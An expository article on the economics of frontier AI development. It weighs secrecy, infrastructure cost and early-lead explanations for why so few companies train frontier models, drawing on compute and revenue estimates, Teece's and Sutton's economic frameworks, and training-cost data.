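# Why so few companies build frontier AI: secrecy or the cost of infrastructure

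## How concentrated is frontier AI development?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. In late 2026 such models write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Roughly a dozen companies, called frontier developers, train them. Nearly all are in the United States and China, and two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, collect most of the revenue. People who follow the industry disagree about why there are so few developers. Some point to the developers' secrecy, some to the cost of the work, and some to the advantages of starting early.

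### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the result. During training, a computer runs the function on a passage, compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and developers measure the training data in tokens. In later stages of training, the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

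A model's weights are its trained parameter values, stored as a set of files. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model to answer requests, which is called inference. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through apps or an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends requests. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, usually without the training data or a full account of the training method. Some of these releases are very large. The newest version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026).

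Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the computer makes a prediction, and about four more when it works out the correction. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and then N counts only that fraction. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and would need about 96 years. Ten thousand of them, running at a third of that speed, would need about eleven days.

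That sum covers only the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) list the work that comes before it: experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas that may fail, and models the company never releases. A developer therefore needs far more computing capacity than its published models suggest, so counting its chips is a better guide to its resources than adding up its training runs.

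### Who the frontier developers are

No official list exists. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) applies the term both to the developers with the most compute and to poorer ones whose models or techniques can compete worldwide. Five American organisations qualify on resources:

- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT
- Anthropic, which makes Claude
- Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini
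- Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier AI division of Facebook's parent company
- xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI

The leading Chinese developers qualify as frontier companies because of how capable their models are, and six are regularly named. ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Alibaba are large internet businesses with AI divisions, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax are much smaller and have AI as their main business. The group has no clear boundary. Tencent also trains widely used models, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, a food-delivery platform, had trained one with 1.6 trillion parameters. Outside the United States and China, the usual candidate is Mistral, in France.

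A dozen or so competitors would not be unusually few in most industries. How concentrated frontier AI development looks depends on whether one measures computing capacity, income or model quality.

### Compute

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s.

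Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated how much AI compute the five American developers had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) updated these rough figures to medians with 90% ranges.

| Developer | May 2026 estimate (H100-equivalents) | September 2026 median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
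| Google DeepMind | perhaps just under half of Google's 4 million in operation | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

According to the May account, the five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the September medians, which total about 6.1 million, are 38% of that. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for the developers. A share below half is therefore likely but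 not certain. The rest of the compute runs recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific models, open-weight language models and the work of smaller developers.

The figures for individual companies vary in quality because developers rarely say which chips they have. OpenAI's is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is a rival's estimate, and it fits poorly with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing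 in 2025. For Google and Meta, it is hard to work out how many of the parent company's chips go to the frontier lab rather than to advertising, cloud customers and other uses.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic became the two leaders in revenue while renting virtually all of their compute from such companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own a great deal of hardware, but none of them is on the list above.

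Epoch AI's explorer does not yet cover Chinese developers, so no comparable figures exist for them. They certainly work with less. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts the whole Chinese buildout at 15–20% of American investment.

The end-2025 figures are also going out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15–20% of operating compute then, and OpenAI's capacity had been quadrupling every year while the world's tripled. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the two companies are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and could take 40–50% of what is added in 2027. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he extends the trend to the conclusion in the title, though he says the two would have to pay far more for chips than they do now.

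### Revenue

Revenue is much more concentrated than compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) at $105 billion in August 2026. It cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI market in June, rising towards $200 billion. The two companies were therefore earning more than half of the market's revenue by the summer, although they had less than a fifth of the world's AI compute at the start of the year.

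The six leading Chinese AI firms together have about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese-language article by 张, gives the breakdown from that research: about $4 billion a year for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The first two figures mostly reflect sales of access to models and leave out whatever AI adds to ByteDance's advertising or Alibaba's shops, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

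Revenue figures for the two leaders also need care, because the companies count sales through partners differently. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that OpenAI's annualised revenue in October was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion as of 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The choice of method changes the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI but makes little difference to the gap between these two companies and the rest.

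Open models also have a much larger share of AI use than of revenue. Mozilla estimated in its 2026 report on open-source AI that they account for roughly a third of use and 4% of revenue. The usage figure is harder to believe than the revenue figure because of where the data comes from. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that the analysis draws on a survey of developers and on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models from many companies. OpenRouter's customers are more likely than most people to choose a cheap open model, and its data doesn't include people who use ChatGPT directly. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, citing the same Mozilla report, gives the share of use as 20% of tokens, which is still several times the share of revenue.

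A company that releases its model's weights can win a large share of use and still earn very little from it. On 26 August 2026, Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter and released the weights. A day later, twelve other companies were selling access to the model. By mid-September there were 26, eight of them charging less than Zhipu, and Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on the site had fallen from 88% to 22% while total use of the model grew. 张 reports that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

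### Capability

Several firms score close together at the top of the capability rankings. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first on its composite index of test results, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Zhipu and Google. The order changes with each release. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

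### Three explanations

The secrecy explanation holds that few companies build frontier AI because the leading developers don't disclose how large their models are, how much compute went into them, what data they used or which methods worked. A newcomer has to rediscover all this by trial and error, and each trial is expensive.

According to the cost explanation, secrecy keeps companies out of frontier AI less than expense does. Chips, data centres and research cost more than almost any company can raise, and a newcomer with a complete set of instructions would still have to pay for them. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

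According to the early-lead explanation, a modest head start for the first companies can grow into a gap that is hard to close with either money or information. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which is used to build better AI. Customers' data, skilled staff and AI tools that speed up research may reinforce a lead in the same way.

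Whether secrecy or the cost of infrastructure looks like the better explanation can depend on whether concentration is measured by revenue, compute or model rankings. Moonshot and Zhipu know how to train a model that ranks near the top, so ignorance of the basic methods can't be why they earn so little. Their prices, their customers and their habit of publishing weights are more likely explanations. Frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so the total supply doesn't explain why others didn't build frontier models. Either nobody else could assemble enough compute in one place, or those who could had other uses for it or did not know how to turn it into a frontier model. If a developer's secrets reach its competitors within months, that could explain why so many firms rank close together, while having little effect on how revenue is divided.

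## What does each explanation predict?

Much of the economics of AI concentration goes back to a 1986 article by the economist David Teece on why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that article, describes what happened to EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years, and was out of the business by the eighth. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such an advanced machine, and EMI was badly placed to provide them. General Electric and Technicare already knew how to sell and service medical equipment. Once the scanner was on the market, rivals could also study it and copy its essential features.

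Teece explains such outcomes with two concepts. Appropriability is how well an innovator can stop others from using what it has learned. It depends on the law and the technology. Coca-Cola can protect the formula for its syrup, but nobody could stop others from using the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources. Complementary assets are the other things a company needs to profit from an idea, such as factories, distributors or service staff. When appropriability is tight, the innovator has time to build or buy these assets. When it is loose, others copy the idea, and most of the profit can go to whoever controls the assets that are hard to get.

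In these terms, the secrecy explanation is that appropriability in frontier AI is tight, while the cost explanation is that complementary assets, above all computing capacity, matter more. However, Teece was asking who profits from an innovation, not how many companies can enter a market.

His framework also makes it harder to argue that chips are the barrier. Teece separates generic assets, which serve many products, from specialised ones, such as the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. Owners of generic assets have little power because their customers can go to another supplier. Chips look generic, since an H100 can train anyone's model and even OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs. If chips keep companies out, it is mostly because a newcomer needs so many at once. In a shortage, however, even a generic asset can become what Teece calls a bottleneck, and its owners can then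 choose whom to supply.

### Six assets that may keep newcomers out

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's framework to AI. They argue that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep capable companies out for long, but that established developers' control of complementary assets will probably produce a highly concentrated market. They name six such assets:

- **Compute environment:** the chips, networks and software that a developer needs to train a large model
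- **Model serving:** the capacity to answer customers' requests quickly and reliably
- **Safety and governance:** testing, audits and other procedures that reassure regulators and customers
- **Benchmarks and metrics:** the tests that developers use to measure and compare models
- **Non-public training data:** text, images and other material that a newcomer can't simply collect from the web
- **Data network effects:** a loop in which people's use of a model produces data that improves it, and the better model attracts more people

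Other industries give some reason to think that know-how is not enough to compete with market leaders. Competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop, but both companies kept their lead. Patents on formulations of synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market. Secrecy and patents also don't guarantee a monopoly, since several companies often succeed with different drugs of the same type.

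Some of the six assets are more convincing as barriers than others. The evidence is most concrete for compute. Azoulay and colleagues cite Meta's plan to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices. They say it is too early to tell whether data network effects will favour large developers. Serving looks like a weaker barrier now than it did when they wrote, because the rush of companies selling access to Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash suggests that plenty of firms can serve such a model once they have the weights.

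Azoulay and colleagues also take secrecy more seriously than their main claim suggests. Their interim conclusion is that the pioneers are well protected from imitation, mainly because much of what they know is secret or hard to teach. They expect this protection to weaken as engineers change jobs. Their evidence that secrecy fails comes largely from the leak of Meta's Llama model. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted the model's weights on the forum 4chan. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

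That is good evidence about what happens when weights get out, but weaker evidence about what happens when methods do. The people who downloaded Llama could modify a finished model without learning how to train one from scratch, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept attracting customers with their private models. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that free weights don't supply the assets needed to build the next model. They compare this to Android, which Google licenses freely but which has led to few new phone operating systems.

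### The case for secrecy

Surveys of manufacturers provide more support for the secrecy explanation. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business about how companies protect the returns from innovation. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, ran a similar survey of 1,478 industrial research labs in 1994. They found that companies tended to emphasize secrecy and lead time (being first) most and, in most industries, patents least. Secrecy had also become much more important for protecting new products since the earlier survey.

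Secrecy was often the main protection for new production processes, and a training method resembles a production process. Customers use the finished model and never see how the developer made it. Teece argues that trade secrets in general work only if a company can sell the product without revealing the technology.

The surveys can't show whether secrecy or cost keeps companies out, because they record what managers believed protected the profits from their innovations. A secret can be profitable for a year or two without keeping anyone out of the market. When Cohen and colleagues looked at which forms of protection went together, they found that lead time was grouped with manufacturing and sales capabilities, while secrecy was usually separate. The value of being first may therefore support the cost and early-lead explanations as much as it supports secrecy.

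Some industries do seem to depend on secrets. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, by the blogger tmychow, gives the example of proprietary trading, in which firms trade with their own money. Employees who leave may have to wait up to three years before joining a competitor, and firms go to court over leaks. In 2014 one firm, G-Research, used a private prosecution to put a former researcher in prison. AI developers in California can't fully copy this arrangement because the state bans noncompete agreements.

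Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious case for the secrecy explanation in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He estimated that better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly three each year. Leading developers had largely stopped publishing the techniques behind these gains. A company that missed a few years of them would need many times as much compute to keep up, so a developer's secrets could be worth as much as a far larger cluster of chips. Aschenbrenner also expected developers to diverge further, because they were running short of useful internet text and each would have to find its own way to keep improving.

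How much the secrets are worth depends on how long they last. The compute factor is the number of times more compute a developer without some advantage would need for the same performance. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year and outsiders learn every technique L years late, then

compute factor = g^L

At half an order of magnitude a year, g is about 3.2. A delay of four months gives a factor of about 1.5, a delay of one year gives 3.2, and a delay of two years gives 10. This sum assumes that the leaders publish none of their progress, and anything they do publish brings the factor down. (Other researchers have tried to estimate compute factors statistically.)

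The weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument is the delay. He thought the labs' security was very poor and that a determined government could steal their secrets, and he urged the labs to guard them better. His argument is more persuasive about what secrets could be worth to a developer that kept them than about why there were so few frontier developers when he wrote.

### Fixed costs and cheap products

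Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, accept that the end of open publication made it harder for newcomers to catch up, but they put more weight on the cost of making a model. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, and pays less to adapt the model to a particular job. After that, each answer costs little to produce, so the developer's average cost falls as it sells more. Economists call this economies of scale. The same model can also edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in code, so one training run serves many markets. These economies of scope also favour a large seller.

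Even so, Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Based on the leaderboard scores, OpenAI's top-ranked model would win only 57.7% of direct comparisons with the fourth-ranked model, from Anthropic. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra call this close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price roughly equals the cost of supplying one more unit.

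Prices this low can't last when fixed costs are high, because a company that charges only its running costs never earns back what it spent on training. Investors can cover the losses for as long as they expect large profits later. If they don't, companies leave the market until those that remain can charge more. Korinek and Vipra point out that something similar happened with digital platforms in the 2000s, when many companies entered, lost money for years, and gave way to a few dominant ones. They suspect that rising costs helped push three AI start-ups, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, into deals with larger companies in 2024. Low prices are therefore poor evidence that a market will keep many competitors.

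### How many companies can the market hold?

The economist John Sutton worked out a simple relationship between fixed costs and the number of companies in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, restate it. The model assumes Cournot competition, in which each company chooses how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. Suppose that customers spend a fixed total, S, whatever the price, and that N identical companies share the market. The number of companies follows in three steps:

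1. Each company expands until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. At that point, the margin between price and variable cost is 1/N of the price.
2. Each company's revenue is S/N, and it keeps 1/N of that as margin, so it earns S/N² before fixed costs.
3. If every company has a fixed cost of F, others keep entering until S/N² would fall below F. The largest number that fits is √(S/F), rounded down.

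In a hypothetical market, customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models, and each developer has fixed costs of $5 billion a year. With four developers, each earns $6.25 billion a year before fixed costs, enough to cover them. A fifth developer would reduce that to $4 billion each, so it wouldn't enter.

Now suppose the first developer keeps its methods secret, and every later one has to spend three times as much, $15 billion, to rediscover them. A second developer can expect to earn $25 billion, so it enters. A third can expect to earn only about $11 billion, so it stays out. If fixed costs are $50 million instead of $5 billion, dozens of developers can enter with or without secrecy.

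| Fixed cost | Cost to entrants | Developers that fit | Price above variable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | the same | 4 | 33% |
| $5 billion | three times as much | 2 | 100% |
| $50 million | the same | 44 | 2% |
| $50 million | three times as much | 25 | 4% |

In this model, secrecy multiplies the cost of entry. It removes roughly half of the developers whether the fixed cost is $50 million or $5 billion. At the lower cost, customers would hardly notice the fall from 44 developers to 25. At the higher cost, the fall from four to two raises the price from a third above variable cost to twice variable cost. Secrecy therefore matters most when costs are already high. High costs can produce a small industry without secrecy, since raising the fixed cost from $50 million to $5 billion reduces the number of developers from 44 to four. For secrecy to have the same effect when the fixed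 cost is $50 million, it would have to make entry a hundred times more expensive.

Real companies, unlike those in the model, don't sell identical products, and some have investors or parent companies willing to pay for years of losses. If developers compete as hard on price as Korinek and Vipra describe, each earns less than the Cournot formula implies, and fewer than four can cover their costs.

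### When costs grow with the market

Under the formula, a growing market makes room for more companies only if it grows faster than fixed costs. If customers' spending quadruples to $400 billion and fixed costs stay at $5 billion, eight developers fit instead of four. If fixed costs also quadruple, the number stays at four, and if they grow faster than the market, it falls. Sutton's main contribution was to show when a larger market doesn't make room for more companies. In some industries, technology sets the fixed cost, for instance through the size of the smallest efficient factory. In others, companies choose how much to spend on making their product more attractive. A larger market makes that spending more worthwhile, because a better product can win more customers, and rivals have to match it.

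In Ford and Stern's simulation of such a market, the number of companies rises to about three and then slowly falls as the market keeps growing. Customers are still better off, because quality improves faster than prices rise. A concentrated industry can therefore be a sign of intense competition over quality.

Sutton's evidence came from food and drink industries in Europe, the United States and Japan, where the escalating spending is mostly on advertising. Robinson and Chiang (1996) tested his predictions separately in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust* and found support for most of them. Markets in which companies choose how much to spend had a higher minimum concentration, and that minimum fell more slowly as markets grew.

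In a later book, *Technology and Market Structure*, Sutton extended the idea to research spending. An industry can spend heavily on research and still have many companies if each improvement helps only one group of customers, because specialists can serve the other groups. When research improves products for every group, specialists lose that protection. tmychow thinks frontier AI is closer to the second situation, because more compute has tended to improve models at everything, and compares AI developers with chip manufacturers. In the early 2000s, 26 companies could make 130-nanometre chips, which were advanced at the time. In 2020, only three could make 7-nanometre chips, and a leading factory cost about a thousand times what one had cost in the early 1970s.

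The comparison with chipmaking supports the cost explanation only if AI development keeps getting more expensive relative to what customers spend. Korinek and Vipra expected the cost of a leading model to keep rising quickly and the market to grow as well, but they thought it unclear which would grow faster.

### Secrets and tacit know-how

Some of what a developer knows, such as the number of parameters and the mix of training data, is secret only because the company chooses not to publish it. An engineer could write these details down in an afternoon, and a competitor could use them the next day. Tacit know-how is skill that people learn by doing the work and can't easily write down. According to Teece, they can usually pass it on only by demonstrating it.

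Azoulay and colleagues think that training a large model takes much tacit know-how. The underlying mathematics and computer science are in textbooks, but textbooks seldom cover how to deal with messy data or which of many possible settings to try next. Similarly, the basic science of early genetic engineering was public, but for years the techniques spread mainly through long apprenticeships with the scientists who had pioneered them. In April 2022 Meta tried to make more of this experience available by publishing the training log books for OPT, a large language model. The logs recorded many of the steps needed to train the model, though engineers probably learn less from reading about a failed run than from having to rescue one themselves.

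If tacit know-how is the obstacle, publishing a complete recipe would help newcomers less than the secrecy explanation suggests. Hiring experienced people would help more, but Korinek and Vipra note that new companies often have to pay a premium to recruit them from the leading companies. They also note that researchers prefer employers with enough compute for ambitious work, so a company with plenty of chips can acquire know-how more easily.

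Tacit know-how makes the evidence harder to interpret. An engineer who changes jobs brings both secrets and know-how to the new employer, so a company that catches up after a round of hiring may have gained either. Know-how also overlaps with the other explanations. A newcomer can develop it by running many experiments, which cost money, and the leaders have more of it partly because they started earlier.

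### What an early lead adds

A head start keeps others out only if something makes it grow or at least stops it from shrinking. Korinek and Vipra examine the forces that let a few digital platforms take over their markets. Economies of scale and scope apply to AI as well. Network effects are much weaker than on a social network, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Data from users helps, but it isn't the main source of improvement, and a follower can catch up if each additional batch of data adds less than the one before. Habit may matter more, because people who are used to one chatbot have little reason to try another that is only slightly better.

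They also describe a feedback loop specific to AI. A developer with better models can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model sooner. If progress doesn't become much harder, the leader pulls further ahead each time. The loop from revenue to compute that You and Bye describe would work similarly.

A stable lead fits all the explanations, but the early-lead explanation more distinctively predicts that the gap should widen even when a follower has similar funding and knows the same methods. If the leader falls behind for a year and then returns to the front, the feedback from an early lead can't be very strong.

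### Predictions

The clearest way to separate secrecy from cost is to look at cases where only one changes. If a leader publishes its methods, newcomers gain information but no chips. A very rich company entering the market has money but lacks the leaders' secrets. A chip shortage is a less decisive test because secrets become more valuable when chips are scarce. A developer that needs a third as much compute as its rivals will cope better with a shortage, and an observer could mistake its better methods for better access to chips.

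Rising costs are ambiguous for the same reason. When secrecy multiplies the cost of entry, the extra amount newcomers pay grows with the leaders' own spending. The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the main reason for concentration and other conditions stay the same.

| Event | Secrecy | Tacit know-how | Cost | Early lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader publishes its methods | Several new companies reach the frontier soon afterwards | Little changes until newcomers gain experience or hire people who have it | Companies that already have enough compute improve, but few new ones reach the frontier | The gap narrows briefly, then widens again |
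| Methods or weights leak | Leaked methods let recipients catch up; leaked weights let them match one model | Recipients can use and adapt a leaked model but struggle to build its successor | Many adapted models appear, but few new frontier developers | The leader keeps most of its customers and moves ahead with its next model |
| A rich newcomer enters | It spends heavily and stays behind until it learns the secrets | It catches up after hiring and training an experienced team | It catches up about as fast as it can obtain chips and data centres | It has to spend more than the leader did and still struggles to win customers |
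| Chips become scarce | Developers with the best private methods gain on the rest | Experienced teams get more out of the chips they have | Companies without chips fall behind even if they know the methods | Leaders use their revenue and existing contracts to secure supply |
| Frontier costs rise | The number of developers falls mainly where newcomers have to repeat expensive experiments | Practice costs more, so newcomers take longer to learn | The number of developers falls unless customers' spending or outside funding keeps up | Leaders can pay from revenue, and the gap widens |

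## What does it cost to reach the frontier and stay there?

Whether frontier AI is expensive enough to keep companies out depends partly on which costs one counts. Estimates of a model's cost, including the famously low one for DeepSeek's V3, often cover only the final training run and leave out experiments, failed runs, staff, data and serving customers.

### The final training run

A developer that trains a model on its own chips still has the chips afterwards, so the purchase price overstates what the run cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, counted only the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, which gives

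training cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years of use × 0.32

plus electricity. A chip-year is one chip running for a year, and the value per chip includes a share of the servers and networking. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and trains a model for 90 days. It pays $300 million for the hardware, but the run uses only about 2,470 chip-years and costs about $24 million.

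Cottier and colleagues applied this method to 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. From 2016, the cost of such models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, although its hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. A second method, based on cloud rental prices, gave nearly the same growth rate, but its cost estimates were about twice as high on average.

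On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run, other server components 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including experiments and staff. Hardware accounted for 47–64% of that cost, staff for 29–49% if their shares in the company count as pay, and energy for 2–6%. The hardware cost of full development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4.

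If the trend continued, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, offers a partial check on the trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges comes to about $390 million at rental prices, or perhaps $200 million by the depreciation method. The trend predicts about $220 million for February 2025.

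### Experiments and unreleased models

The best available estimate, from Epoch AI, is that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other research.

The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the research cost was spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of actual research spending. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. GPT-4.5's alone could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion if every assumption about it is wrong in the same direction. Even at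 $1.2 billion, about three quarters of the $5 billion would have gone to something other than final runs.

Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two much smaller companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, which had published accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took up 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute over a year, and 12.3% of Zhipu's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations performed than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

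Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, far below OpenAI's ratio of ten. Their range covers the work behind one model, while OpenAI's total includes everything its researchers tried that year. The size of the final run can also be a poor guide to total spending. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's cloud bill more than doubled that year.

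This division makes it harder to separate cost from secrecy. If 90% of research compute goes on finding out what works, a newcomer that already knew could, at the extreme, match an existing model for a tenth of what the leader spent. Followers should therefore be able to use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that prediction but Zhipu's don't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. To overtake the leader, a newcomer would still have to run its own experiments, because nobody knows yet which untested ideas will work.

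### Staff, data and serving customers

Compute is the largest expense at all three companies for which Epoch AI could break down total spending. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its optimistic projections in December 2025, and the other two companies' from published accounts.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
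|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute as a share of total | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Staff costs are 15% of the total at MiniMax and 23% at Zhipu. The cost of data is harder to isolate. Cottier and colleagues left the cost of acquiring data out of their estimates, and the computation needed to generate synthetic data falls under research compute. The "other" row probably includes any data that the two Chinese companies bought, along with their remaining expenses, so they are unlikely to have spent more on data than on compute.

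With most software, an extra user costs almost nothing, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* quotes the rule that ten times as much use of AI costs the provider roughly ten times as much. A successful developer can cover this cost with revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, when it had revenue of $16.3 billion. For companies at this stage, the cost of research is more likely to be a barrier than the cost of answering requests.

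### Spending in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion. That is about $433 million every four days, the same amount the company spent in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025.

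About 70% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went on research. At that share, $50 billion of compute spending would include about $35 billion for research, before staff costs. Sutton's formula divides the size of the market by this figure and takes the square root. For an estimated generative AI market of $175 billion, the result is room for only two such companies. Using Anthropic's 2025 research share of 60% of compute also gives two.

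The formula is crude, but its result matches the concentration of revenue in two companies. The formula doesn't explain the capability rankings. Zhipu spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, and by September 2026 it ranked ahead of Google on one index. Even if Zhipu's spending had grown several times over by then, it would have been far below OpenAI's.

### Can a newcomer simply rent?

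A typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the total at about $8.5 billion a year when the upfront cost is spread over the life of the buildings and servers. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of this at average American industrial prices. The total depends much more on how long the servers stay useful. It rises to about $13 billion a year if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

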